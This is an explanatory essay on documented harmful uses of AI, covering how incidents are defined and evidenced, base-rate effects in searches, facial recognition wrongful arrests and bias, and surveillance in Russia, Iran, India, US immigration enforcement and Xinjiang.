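# Harmful uses of AI on record: surveillance, manipulation and weapons, and what makes them wrong

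## What counts as a harmful use, and how we know about it

A person or organisation uses artificial intelligence harmfully when other people lose money, privacy, dignity, liberty or life as a result. Police forces, welfare offices, armies, shops, fraud rings and school pupils have all done this, often with ordinary software. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a review of cases for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found only a weak link between how capable a system is and how likely it is to do harm. Many of its examples are single-purpose tools.

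### Systems, developers and operators

The most widely used definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's main statute on the technology, has nearly the same wording. Because the system must infer, the definition covers a face matcher, a fraud score and a chatbot but not a spreadsheet that adds up a column.

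The developer builds an AI system, and the operator puts it to use. In Hoffmann's example, an insurance company runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model from OpenAI, which makes OpenAI the developer and the insurer the operator. A swindler who writes his letters with ChatGPT is its operator for that purpose, whatever OpenAI's rules say. European law uses the terms differently. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that "operator" in the Act is a collective word for developers, importers, users and several others. The Act calls the party that uses a system under its own authority the "deployer". That definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private person who fakes a picture of a neighbour isn't a deployer.

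Not everything that goes wrong with such a system is a harmful use of it. In January 2026 a navigation system in Spokane, Washington, reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, and seven people were injured. That was a malfunction, and nobody had used the system against anyone. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists that case alongside a mistaken face match that reportedly put a Tennessee woman in jail for months over a fraud in North Dakota. The second case is harm by error, because someone did use a system on people, for a purpose most of us would accept, and the harm came from its being wrong about one of them.

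Harm by design occurs when a system does what its operator wants. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice cloning to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims, according to a news report indexed by the AI Incident Database. If the charges are true, the software worked as the scammers intended, and a more accurate version would have done more harm.

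Hoffmann uses the phrase "harm by design" more narrowly, for systems whose developer meant them to do harm, and has a separate category, misuse, for people who do harm with a tool not designed for it. She separates them because banning a product and restraining its users are different jobs. But outsiders often can't tell the two apart, and Hoffmann could not decide in 48 of a random sample of 200 incidents. The operator's purpose is usually easier to establish, so the broader sense is more useful for judging uses. It also covers operators who caused harm while pursuing another goal. In another of Hoffmann's cases, Starbucks ran scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted demand, as the company wanted, but left staff with hours that changed from week to week at short notice.

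### Four questions

Harm by design is a description of how harm comes about, and it doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. Hoffmann puts military targeting software under that heading and adds that armies may properly use it against lawful combatants. To get from the description to a judgment one has to ask more, and four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Is the aim wrong?
2. Is the means wrong, even for a good aim?
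3. Was the harm avoidable, or out of proportion to what the use achieved?
4. Can anyone answer for it?

A romance scam is wrong in its aim, but the disputed cases mostly have respectable aims, and the argument is about the means. According to an OECD summary of press reports from July 2026, Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, used face recognition and risk scores to profile thousands of celebrities and other guests, drawing on personal attributes and social media activity. A venue may surely keep troublemakers out, but whether it may keep secret scores on its guests to do so is a separate question, which improving the software would not resolve.

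A use of AI can be disproportionate without anyone intending it. After Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire, the system sent officers out about 70 times a day. A 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites found that officers then took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to make an arrest. To judge the system fairly, we have to weigh these harms against whatever it achieved and consider whether the city could have foreseen them.

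*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found no pattern of greater accountability for incidents where the system's developer and operator were publicly known. Many incidents in which a large technology company both developed and operated the system drew few or no formal responses, while incidents with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes (synthetic images, recordings or videos of real people), produced the greatest demand for legislation. The sample isn't representative, as the paper notes, but the finding is reason enough to separate the question of who did it from whether anyone has to explain, pay or stop.

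### Grades of evidence

Operators of surveillance systems and weapons rarely publish their mistakes, and criminals don't, so the evidence comes from a mix of sources that vary widely in quality.

Court findings are the strongest evidence, because a court can make an operator disclose what it would rather hide and let the other side challenge it. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people, and many lost hours although their health hadn't changed. They complained for some time, but Hoffmann reports that neither the agency nor its supplier found the fault until a lawsuit made them inspect the software. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and had miscalculated for more than 19% of beneficiaries. However, only people with the means to sue get a finding. An indictment or a complaint isn't a finding, so the 57 in Taipei have only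 been accused.

Official inquiries are almost as reliable as courts, and they can reveal patterns that no single case would. When the US road-safety regulator examined many crashes of cars with driver-assistance software, it found repeated cases where the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. But an inquiry is only as reliable as its remit and independence allow, which matters most when a government investigates its own police or army.

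Leaked documents are good evidence of what people inside an organisation knew or planned, but poorer evidence of what was typical, since somebody chose which pages to leak. Reuters reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had projected that 10% of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta answered that the figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" and that the documents gave a selective view (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Meta thus disputed the size of the estimate but conceded that it had made one. An operator has an obvious interest in denying a report, but it also knows the facts, so the claims it leaves undisputed are often the most reliable.

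A company's denial is sometimes better evidence than an entry in an incident database. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage took down email, Teams and the company's AI assistant, Copilot, for over twelve hours. Microsoft denied that AI was the cause. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still logged the outage as an AI incident because Copilot was among the services that failed.

Developers' threat reports describe abuse that AI companies have found on their own systems. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, disclosed that state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT to help with phishing, which is sending fraudulent messages to steal access or information. Because only the developer has the logs, these reports are uniquely informative but nearly impossible to check, and the company picks which cases to publish. Threat reports can also do damage if they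 are wrong. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a security firm's AI-assisted threat report that allegedly led to the blocking of an innocent service's web domains.

Anonymous testimony is the hardest evidence to grade. It may be the only evidence of what happens inside an army unit or an intelligence agency. It is very weak evidence on its own, but it becomes stronger when the journalist knows who the witnesses are, when several of them agree independently, when they describe work they did themselves, and when documents or later events support what they say.

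### The incident databases

Two public collections try to count AI harms. The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened in November 2020 and is modeled on accident records in aviation and computer security. By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1,828. Its editors work from press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, and merge all reports of one event into a single entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the working definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. An entry may therefore record an unproven claim, and many titles include "reportedly" or "purportedly".

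Each entry adds one to the total, however much harm it covers. One entry is about a driverless taxi that reportedly killed a cat in San Francisco. Another covers the whole Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud, children went into foster care and the government resigned.

The other collection is the OECD's monitor, which had about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. The two collections differ in size mostly because their methods differ. For the OECD's monitor, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies events tagged with AI-related terms. Language models then sort these into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles. This process also picks up speeches. The entries for 5 December 2026 include a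 warning about AI from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and an investor's warning about human extinction, both filed as hazards. Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 that week appears twice. An earlier entry, filed as an incident, concerns a claim about layoffs that the monitor's own note describes as "unverified and anonymous".

The totals partly reflect press coverage and what the database's editors look for. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told Booth that closer press scrutiny explains some of the rise. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026, which covers 148 new entries, Atherton describes noticing fake videos around an election in Kosovo and then searching the local press for earlier ones. Kosovo's prominence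 in the resulting list is therefore not evidence that political deepfakes are more common there than elsewhere.

The database also leaves out harms, because most never reach a newspaper. A secret programme is less likely to be reported than a fake video of a celebrity. Hoffmann suspects that the database over-represents whatever attracts attention and misses the slow, dull harms caused by software used in the wrong place.

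The totals also don't measure misuse. In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents, the most common cause by far was system failure, which accounted for 89. But *Emerging threats in AI* (2026), a review article, lists a rise from 441 incidents worldwide in 2019 to 7,979 in 2024 under the heading of misuse statistics. These collections are useful for showing that a kind of harm has happened and for finding the original reports, but they can't be used to measure how common that harm is.

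### Searching a crowd for rare people

Many of the disputed uses of AI are searches for a wanted man in a street, a cheat among claimants, or a fighter among civilians. In all of these searches, when the people sought are rare, even an accurate system can flag more wrong people than right ones.

Call the base rate *p*: the share of the group who really are what the operator is looking for. The hit rate *t* is the share of those people whom the system flags. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of everybody else whom it flags by mistake. Out of the whole group, then, a fraction *pt* are correct alerts and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are false ones, and

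share of alerts that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera that compares their faces with a police watchlist, and 10 of them are on the list. The system flags 90% of people on the list (*t* = 0.9) and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others (*f* = 0.001). It therefore flags 9 people correctly and about 100 wrongly (0.001 × 99,990), so about 8% of its alerts (9 in 109) are correct.

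Nothing is wrong with the camera in this example. The same camera, with the same error rates, does far better where its targets are less rare:

| Wanted people per 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99 | 90% |

An operator who says the system wrongly flags only one innocent passer-by in a thousand and a critic who says more than nine alerts in ten are false can therefore both be right. Catching every wanted person in the crowd of 100,000 would raise the share of correct alerts only from 8% to 9%. For even half the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

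Such a search can still be useful. An alert raises the chance that a given passer-by is on the list from one in 10,000 to about one in 12, which is a good reason to look again but a poor reason to arrest anyone. The harm from false alerts therefore depends largely on how people respond to them. If an officer glances at two photographs and moves on, a hundred false alerts may do little harm. In December 2025, however, a gun-detection system at a Florida school reportedly mistook a clarinet for a gun, and the *AI Incident Roundup* for that winter records that the school went into lockdown.

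The second look also has to be a real one. ETS, an American testing company, used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English exam on behalf of applicants for British visas. Hoffmann reports that the software flagged 97% of the recordings over three years. If one candidate in ten had cheated and the software caught them all, it must also have flagged nearly 97% of the honest candidates. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, probably in part because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The British government relied on these decisions to cancel visas and begin deportations.

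## Facial recognition: naming a stranger from a photograph

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown face with stored pictures of known people and ranks them by resemblance. In a retrospective search, police use it to try to identify a suspect from an image, often from a security camera. In live facial recognition, they use it to compare everyone who passes a street camera with a watchlist. Either way, the software measures only how alike two faces look, and somebody still has to decide whether they belong to the same person.

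### From a face to a list of candidates

The software first finds the face in the picture, locates points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and turns and scales the image so that those points fall in standard positions. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called an embedding. FaceNet, which the Google researchers Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin described in 2015, used 128 numbers, and many later systems use 512. No single number stands for the width of a nose or anything else a person would recognise. The engineers trained FaceNet on photographs three at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted it until photographs of the same person produced more similar lists than photographs of different people. After enough of these adjustments, the network also works on people who weren't in the training photographs.

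Comparing two faces is then simple arithmetic. If **a** and **b** are their embeddings, a common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and is usually near 0 for unrelated faces. The software scores the new face against every embedding in the stored collection, called the gallery. The operator sets a threshold, and the software returns the faces that score above it as candidates. Some police searches instead return a fixed number of top scorers, however low their scores, so the detective gets a list of names even if the culprit isn't in the gallery. Someone then looks through the candidates and picks one or none.

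No threshold perfectly separates pairs of photos of the same person from pairs of different people, because a blurred picture of a man may score lower against his own passport photo than against his cousin's. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more of the people it should find.

The number of false matches also depends on the size of the gallery. A search brings up about as many strangers as the number of people in the gallery multiplied by the chance that two strangers score above the threshold. If that chance is one in a million, a watchlist of 10,000 people triggers an alert for about one innocent passer-by in a hundred. At the same threshold, a search of a gallery of 49 million brings up about 49 strangers. A bigger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, but also more likely to contain someone who resembles a poor photograph of the culprit more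 closely than the culprit does.

Police galleries used to consist mainly of mugshots and, in some American states, driving licences. Clearview AI, a New York company, built a far larger one by copying photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other websites without asking the sites or the people pictured. Kashmir Hill revealed this in the *New York Times* in January 2020, when Clearview had about 3 billion images. It later advertised more than 50 billion. An officer uploads a face and gets back other photographs of what may be the same person, each with a link to the page it came from, where the officer can often find the person's name, employer and some friends. People who have never been arrested or posted a picture of themselves can still be in the gallery if they appear in a friend's holiday photos. European regulators have fined the company, with limited effect.

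### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave the police its video. The image was poorly suited to facial recognition. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, filed for Williams, describes a grainy picture, bad lighting and a suspect who wasn't looking at the camera.

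An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video against the state's gallery of 49 million photographs. An expired driving licence belonging to Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, came up ninth in the list of candidates. A Detroit detective showed an employee of the security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included the one from the licence. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. She picked Williams, and the detective obtained a warrant.

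In January 2020 officers handcuffed Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two small daughters, and the police held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the picture of the thief, he held it beside his own face. One of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong, but they didn't release him right away. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

An examiner, a detective, a witness and a magistrate were all supposed to act as checks between the software and the arrest. But the witness had only the same video that the software had used for its search, so her choice was hardly independent evidence. The police had not established where Williams was on the day of the theft.

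James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said that if officers used the technology by itself to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". Williams's lawyers quote the remark against the city. Most of the names on a long list of lookalikes are bound to be wrong, so the remark doesn't mean that the software gets 96% of comparisons wrong.

Williams sued in 2021, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a set of rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Officers may not arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or hold a line-up based on a match without independent, reliable evidence tying the person to the crime. They also may not seek a warrant based only on a match followed by a line-up. Yu and Wessler single out this last rule when they describe the settlement in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the ACLU. The city also agreed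 to train its officers in the technology's weaknesses and to audit the warrants it had obtained with face matches since 2017.

The line-up rules matter most, because a ban on arresting people from a match alone would not have prevented Williams's arrest, since the detective also had a witness. The ACLU explains that the usual American line-up puts the suspect among five "filler" photographs. If software has chosen the suspect from millions of people for his resemblance to the culprit, he will probably look more like the culprit than any of the fillers, and an honest witness will tend to pick him. The ACLU (2024) called such identifications "inherently suggestive" in a brief for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant.

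### Other wrongful arrests and the Kentucky ruling

By June 2026, 15 people were known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of that March. Both tallies cover only publicised cases, and the true number is almost certainly higher, since a suspect may never learn that software picked him out. The 14 people Yu and Wessler named in April do not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, the plaintiff in the Kentucky case.

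Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software alone. Defenders of the technology can fairly point out that 15 is a tiny number by comparison. But the ratio isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the searches led to an arrest, or how many of the people arrested were innocent and couldn't prove it.

The longest detention Yu and Wessler describe is that of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland. Someone had impersonated customers at Maryland banks and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that face recognition software had identified her, but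 not who had run the search or how. He told police in two other counties even less, writing that the suspect was "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought Williams looked like the woman in the bank's image. Williams spent six months in jail, although her social media posts indicated that she had been in Oklahoma.

By the third county, a tip from an unknown member of an email list looked like another police force's finding. Yu and Wessler report that the tainted step in at least seven other cases was a line-up. Some of the mismatches should have been obvious. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, and Trevis Williams of New York was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man the police wanted. In New Jersey, the police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA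 and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because a facial recognition match needs corroboration and he had none.

A magistrate can stop a bad arrest only if the police pass on what they know. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, spent a night in jail on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that he told police he had been more than 300 miles away. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer's sworn warrant application left out the poor quality of the image, the differences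 between Dillon's features and the suspect's, and a search of number-plate records that had not placed his vehicles in the county around that time.

The Kentucky case depends on the same question. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Osorio in 2024 for trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He held that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, a doctrine that protects officials from being sued personally unless they broke a clearly established rule. Meredith saw good reason to think that no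 warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't decide the facts.

The ruling adds a possible personal consequence for officers to a rule that already existed. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's own policy treated matches only as leads, and a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that the process does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Clearview likewise states that its results are inadmissible in court. Cleveland police still used one to obtain a search warrant in a murder case, and the trial judge threw out the evidence, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. When the rule is enforced this late, a court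 may lose good evidence along with bad. The NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, defended the judge's decision in a later brief, arguing that the detective's warrant application contained false statements.

Indiana has put a protection like Detroit's into state law, and more than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology altogether. Jones (2026) proposes regulating it through a special warrant in *The Face of Criminality*. I think Detroit's approach best fits the errors on record, because it requires detectives to find other evidence before they show anyone a line-up.

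### Errors by race and sex

Most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match are Black. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups than for others. NIST still tests algorithms and publishes each one's false match rates by sex, age and region of birth. False matches are typically most common for women born in West Africa and rarest for men born in Eastern Europe, but the gaps vary greatly between algorithms. An industry average is therefore of little use to a police force, which needs the figures for its own software at the match threshold it uses.

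Britain got such figures in December 2025, when the Home Office, the interior ministry, published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that police used for retrospective searches of their national database. At a low threshold, the share of searches that wrongly produced a match was:

| Person searched for | False match rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
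| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The gap between Black men and Black women is larger than the one between Black men and white people, so a table by race alone would have hidden the larger gap.

Police chiefs had known of the problem for over a year. The *Guardian* reported that they first ordered forces to use a higher match threshold, which reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the lost leads, and the chiefs soon reversed the order. Nobody had set out to use a biased system, but the chiefs knowingly accepted the bias to get more leads. The Home Office said in 2025 that it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

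Error rates only partly explain who gets arrested. Mugshot galleries over-represent the people police already arrest most, and detectives decide which crimes deserve a search. Making error rates equal across groups would not change either of these factors.

### What British police gain from live cameras

The strongest case for the technology comes from London. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces with live facial recognition. By the force's own count, the cameras raised 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and officers made 962 arrests. The cameras also picked out a convicted sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order, and a court later jailed him.

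On these figures 99.5% of alerts were correct, so critics who say that most live alerts are false are wrong about London today. In the worked example, with 10 wanted people per 100,000, only 8% were correct. The difference comes mainly from the false alarm rate, which was about one in 315,000 rather than the one in a thousand assumed in the example. A strict threshold and a small watchlist can nearly remove the base-rate problem.

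The figures don't include misses, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 trial, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist, but at a looser setting than London's, so the rate on the street is probably lower. According to a local report summarised in Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), police in Norwich scanned over 7,000 passers-by in November 2026 without a match. The police can't tell whether the system missed a wanted person or none came by.

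The London figures also do not show how many of the 962 people officers would have caught anyway, or what the same officers would have achieved on other work. Finding out would require a comparison with similar areas without cameras.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The sample is small but still informative. If a third of the faces scanned had belonged to Black people, chance alone would produce eight or more about once in 300 such years. If half had, it would happen about once in 18. The force doesn't record the ethnicity of everyone who walks past, so it can't say which assumption is closer to the truth.

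In February 2024, a false facial recognition alert led officers near London Bridge to stop Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works against knife crime. They asked for his fingerprints even though he had shown them identification.

Police use of facial recognition is spreading. Merseyside's force planned to use live cameras in Liverpool with Home Office funding, and London's gave 100 officers face recognition on their phones in a pilot, according to reports collected in Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). Officers using phones choose whose face to check, whereas a fixed camera scans everyone who passes. The yearly totals for cameras won't show how officers make that choice.

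### When the match is right

A better algorithm would have spared Robert Williams but not Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow police identified correctly. In August 2019 Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison, and a sign about his case. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him, and detained him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280) for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

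Glukhin argued that the police had used face recognition to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the metro's cameras. The Russian government neither confirmed nor denied it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights inferred that he was right, given how quickly he was identified and the lack of any other explanation. The judges unanimously found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. He had endangered nobody, and the court held that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society under the rule of law. The court accepted that fighting crime may justify modern surveillance, so it did not condemn every face search. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, and the ruling did not lead to the cameras' removal.

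Iran uses cameras to enforce a rule that is itself wrong, the requirement that women cover their hair. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women who didn't comply. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the authorities had installed face recognition at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran to find students without headscarves. The mission also described drones watching public places and a phone app, Nazer, through which approved users report uncovered women in cars. The car's owner then gets a text message and may lose the vehicle. The number plate is enough to identify the owner, so the many car cases are weak evidence of how widely Iran uses face recognition. But the government has openly said that it wants to identify uncovered women, and more accurate face recognition would help it do so.

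Delhi's police acquired face recognition in 2018 to trace missing children. By December 2019, the *Indian Express* reported, they were using it to compare people arriving at a rally for Prime Minister Narendra Modi with a set of faces that included some filmed at protests. The aim was to keep out anyone who might shout slogans or raise a banner. The police later told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, that they treated a similarity score of 80% as a positive match, which doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. In November 2026 police in Andhra Pradesh opened a command centre that combines face recognition with drones, and the city of Davanagere has a checkpoint that uses face recognition. At a checkpoint, police can turn back a known protester before a demonstration begins, without bringing a charge that a court could examine.

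American immigration officers have gone furthest in basing decisions on facial recognition matches. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed, from leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given its officers an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares it with government photographs, including those taken at border crossings, to find the person's name and immigration status. According to an internal document the site later published, people can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, says the app is lawful.

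Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told his staff that it treats a match as a "definitive" determination of status and that officers may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. Detroit detectives, by contrast, must now look for other evidence after a match before they can hold a line-up. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that ICE's app had returned two different wrong names for the same woman.

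## Joining records to pick out suspects

ICE's app identifies a person from their face, then uses their name to look up government files on them. Many other systems don't start with a face. They search the files directly for people who fit a pattern, so someone can become a suspect when there has been no witness, complaint or even crime.

### From scattered files to a list of names

The operator first has to work out which records belong to the same person. A national identity number makes this easy. Without one, software compares names, birth dates and addresses, and assigns records to the same person if they are similar enough. It may then record two women who share a name and a birthday as one claimant with two jobs.

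Correct records can mislead too, because each agency collected them for its own purpose. Australia's Robodebt scheme took yearly income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year. As a result, someone who had claimed benefits while out of work and later found a job seemed to have hidden wages. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 443,000 people in this way.

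Once the records are together, the system has to decide who looks suspicious. Some systems use plain rules: if the driver of a car isn't its registered owner, send an officer. Others add up points:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is 1 if the person has a certain feature and 0 if not, each weight *w* is the number of points for that feature, and *S* is the risk score. The people with the highest scores are referred to investigators. Officials may set the weights themselves, or software may calculate them from past cases. Either method can introduce prejudice, since even the past cases are ones that earlier officials chose to pursue. Removing nationality from the features may change little if the model still uses a person's postcode or calls abroad, which can indicate nationality.

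The investigators' findings then go back into the system as new data, which can preserve an old bias indefinitely. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, of whom 5% cheat. Investigators check 2,000 people at random in the first district and find 100 cheats, and check 500 at random in the second and find 25. If the office divides next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the cheats it has found, it will again assign 2,000 to the first district and 500 to the second. The first district will seem to have four times as much fraud every year, although both have the same amount. The office could discover this by comparing cheats per check, which is 5% in both districts, but only because the checks were random. If investigators check only people with high scores, they can't tell how common cheating is among everyone else.

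### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has built the best-documented system of this kind in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. From late 2016 it detained up to a million of them in what it called political education camps. Police and other officials there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which gathers data on residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate through a phone app. The officials report their findings through the same app.

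Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app prompts officials to record a person's height, blood type, car, bank account, religion and relatives, and the platform links all of it to the person's national identity number. The file also includes data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, along with records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.

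The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. One type is people who don't socialise with their neighbours and seldom use the front door. Others are people who have given up their smartphone, whose household uses an abnormal amount of electricity, or who have collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Skype and many programs for getting around censorship.

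One of the 36 types is people who have been through political education. Someone whom the platform flagged by mistake in 2017 and who was then sent to political education would therefore fit one of the types afterwards. The list also includes people linked to someone who is abroad, on the run or already watched by the police, so suspicion spreads through families and acquaintances.

Much of this needs very little artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch found that a large part of the platform seemed to work by simple if-then rules, and doubted that it was as sophisticated as the authorities advertised. The researchers had no password and never connected to the central system, so the app is excellent evidence of what officials were ordered to look for, but not of how often each flag led to detention in a camp.

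A leaked spreadsheet partly fills that gap. Titled "List of IJOP Trainees", it names more than 2,000 people detained in one part of Aksu prefecture between 2016 and 2018 and gives a reason for each detention. An anonymous source sent it to Radio Free Asia, which passed it on. Human Rights Watch (2020) checked whether it was authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and two of its identity numbers also appeared on an official Chinese blacklist. The same source had supplied recordings whose embedded coordinates matched the location of a known camp.

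According to the entry for a woman the organisation calls Ms. T, the platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". The file lists, to the second, four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017. Researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Other people were on the list for studying the Quran without permission, for repeatedly switching off their phones, or for being "born after the 1980s". The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about a tenth of the cases, but even then they didn't allege that anyone had committed or planned violence. In roughly four in five of those terrorism or extremism cases, the person was on the list because of something a relative had supposedly done.

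The spreadsheet lists only detainees from one district, so it doesn't show how many people officials let go. A leaked government bulletin about southern Xinjiang gives some idea. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two in three, to camps.

Officials were supposed to check each name before anyone went to a camp. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, includes an account from Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government and now lives in Germany. He said officers were told that "computers cannot lie" and fearfully followed the software's orders. Leaked emails show engineers at Landasoft, one of the suppliers, rushing to fix a bug that had put hundreds of people in the high-risk category. Reporters checked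 the Landasoft files against phone numbers and public records, according to The Independent.

Arrest quotas made the checks worse. Six former officers and administrators told Kang about the quotas, and a serving official told Human Rights Watch that once they came in "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunks and people who argued with neighbours. The official said that he and his colleagues later faked checks to protect villagers or to get through the work. When the system lost track of someone, they would ask him whether he had been in the fields and write down yes, and these invented answers went back into the platform as data.

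Beijing says it is fighting terrorism, and Xinjiang did suffer deadly attacks, including bombings in 2014. The regional government told Kang that it respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. When the United Nations human rights office criticised the policy in a 2022 report, China replied that the report distorted its laws and "wantonly smears and slanders China" (WorldECR, 2022).

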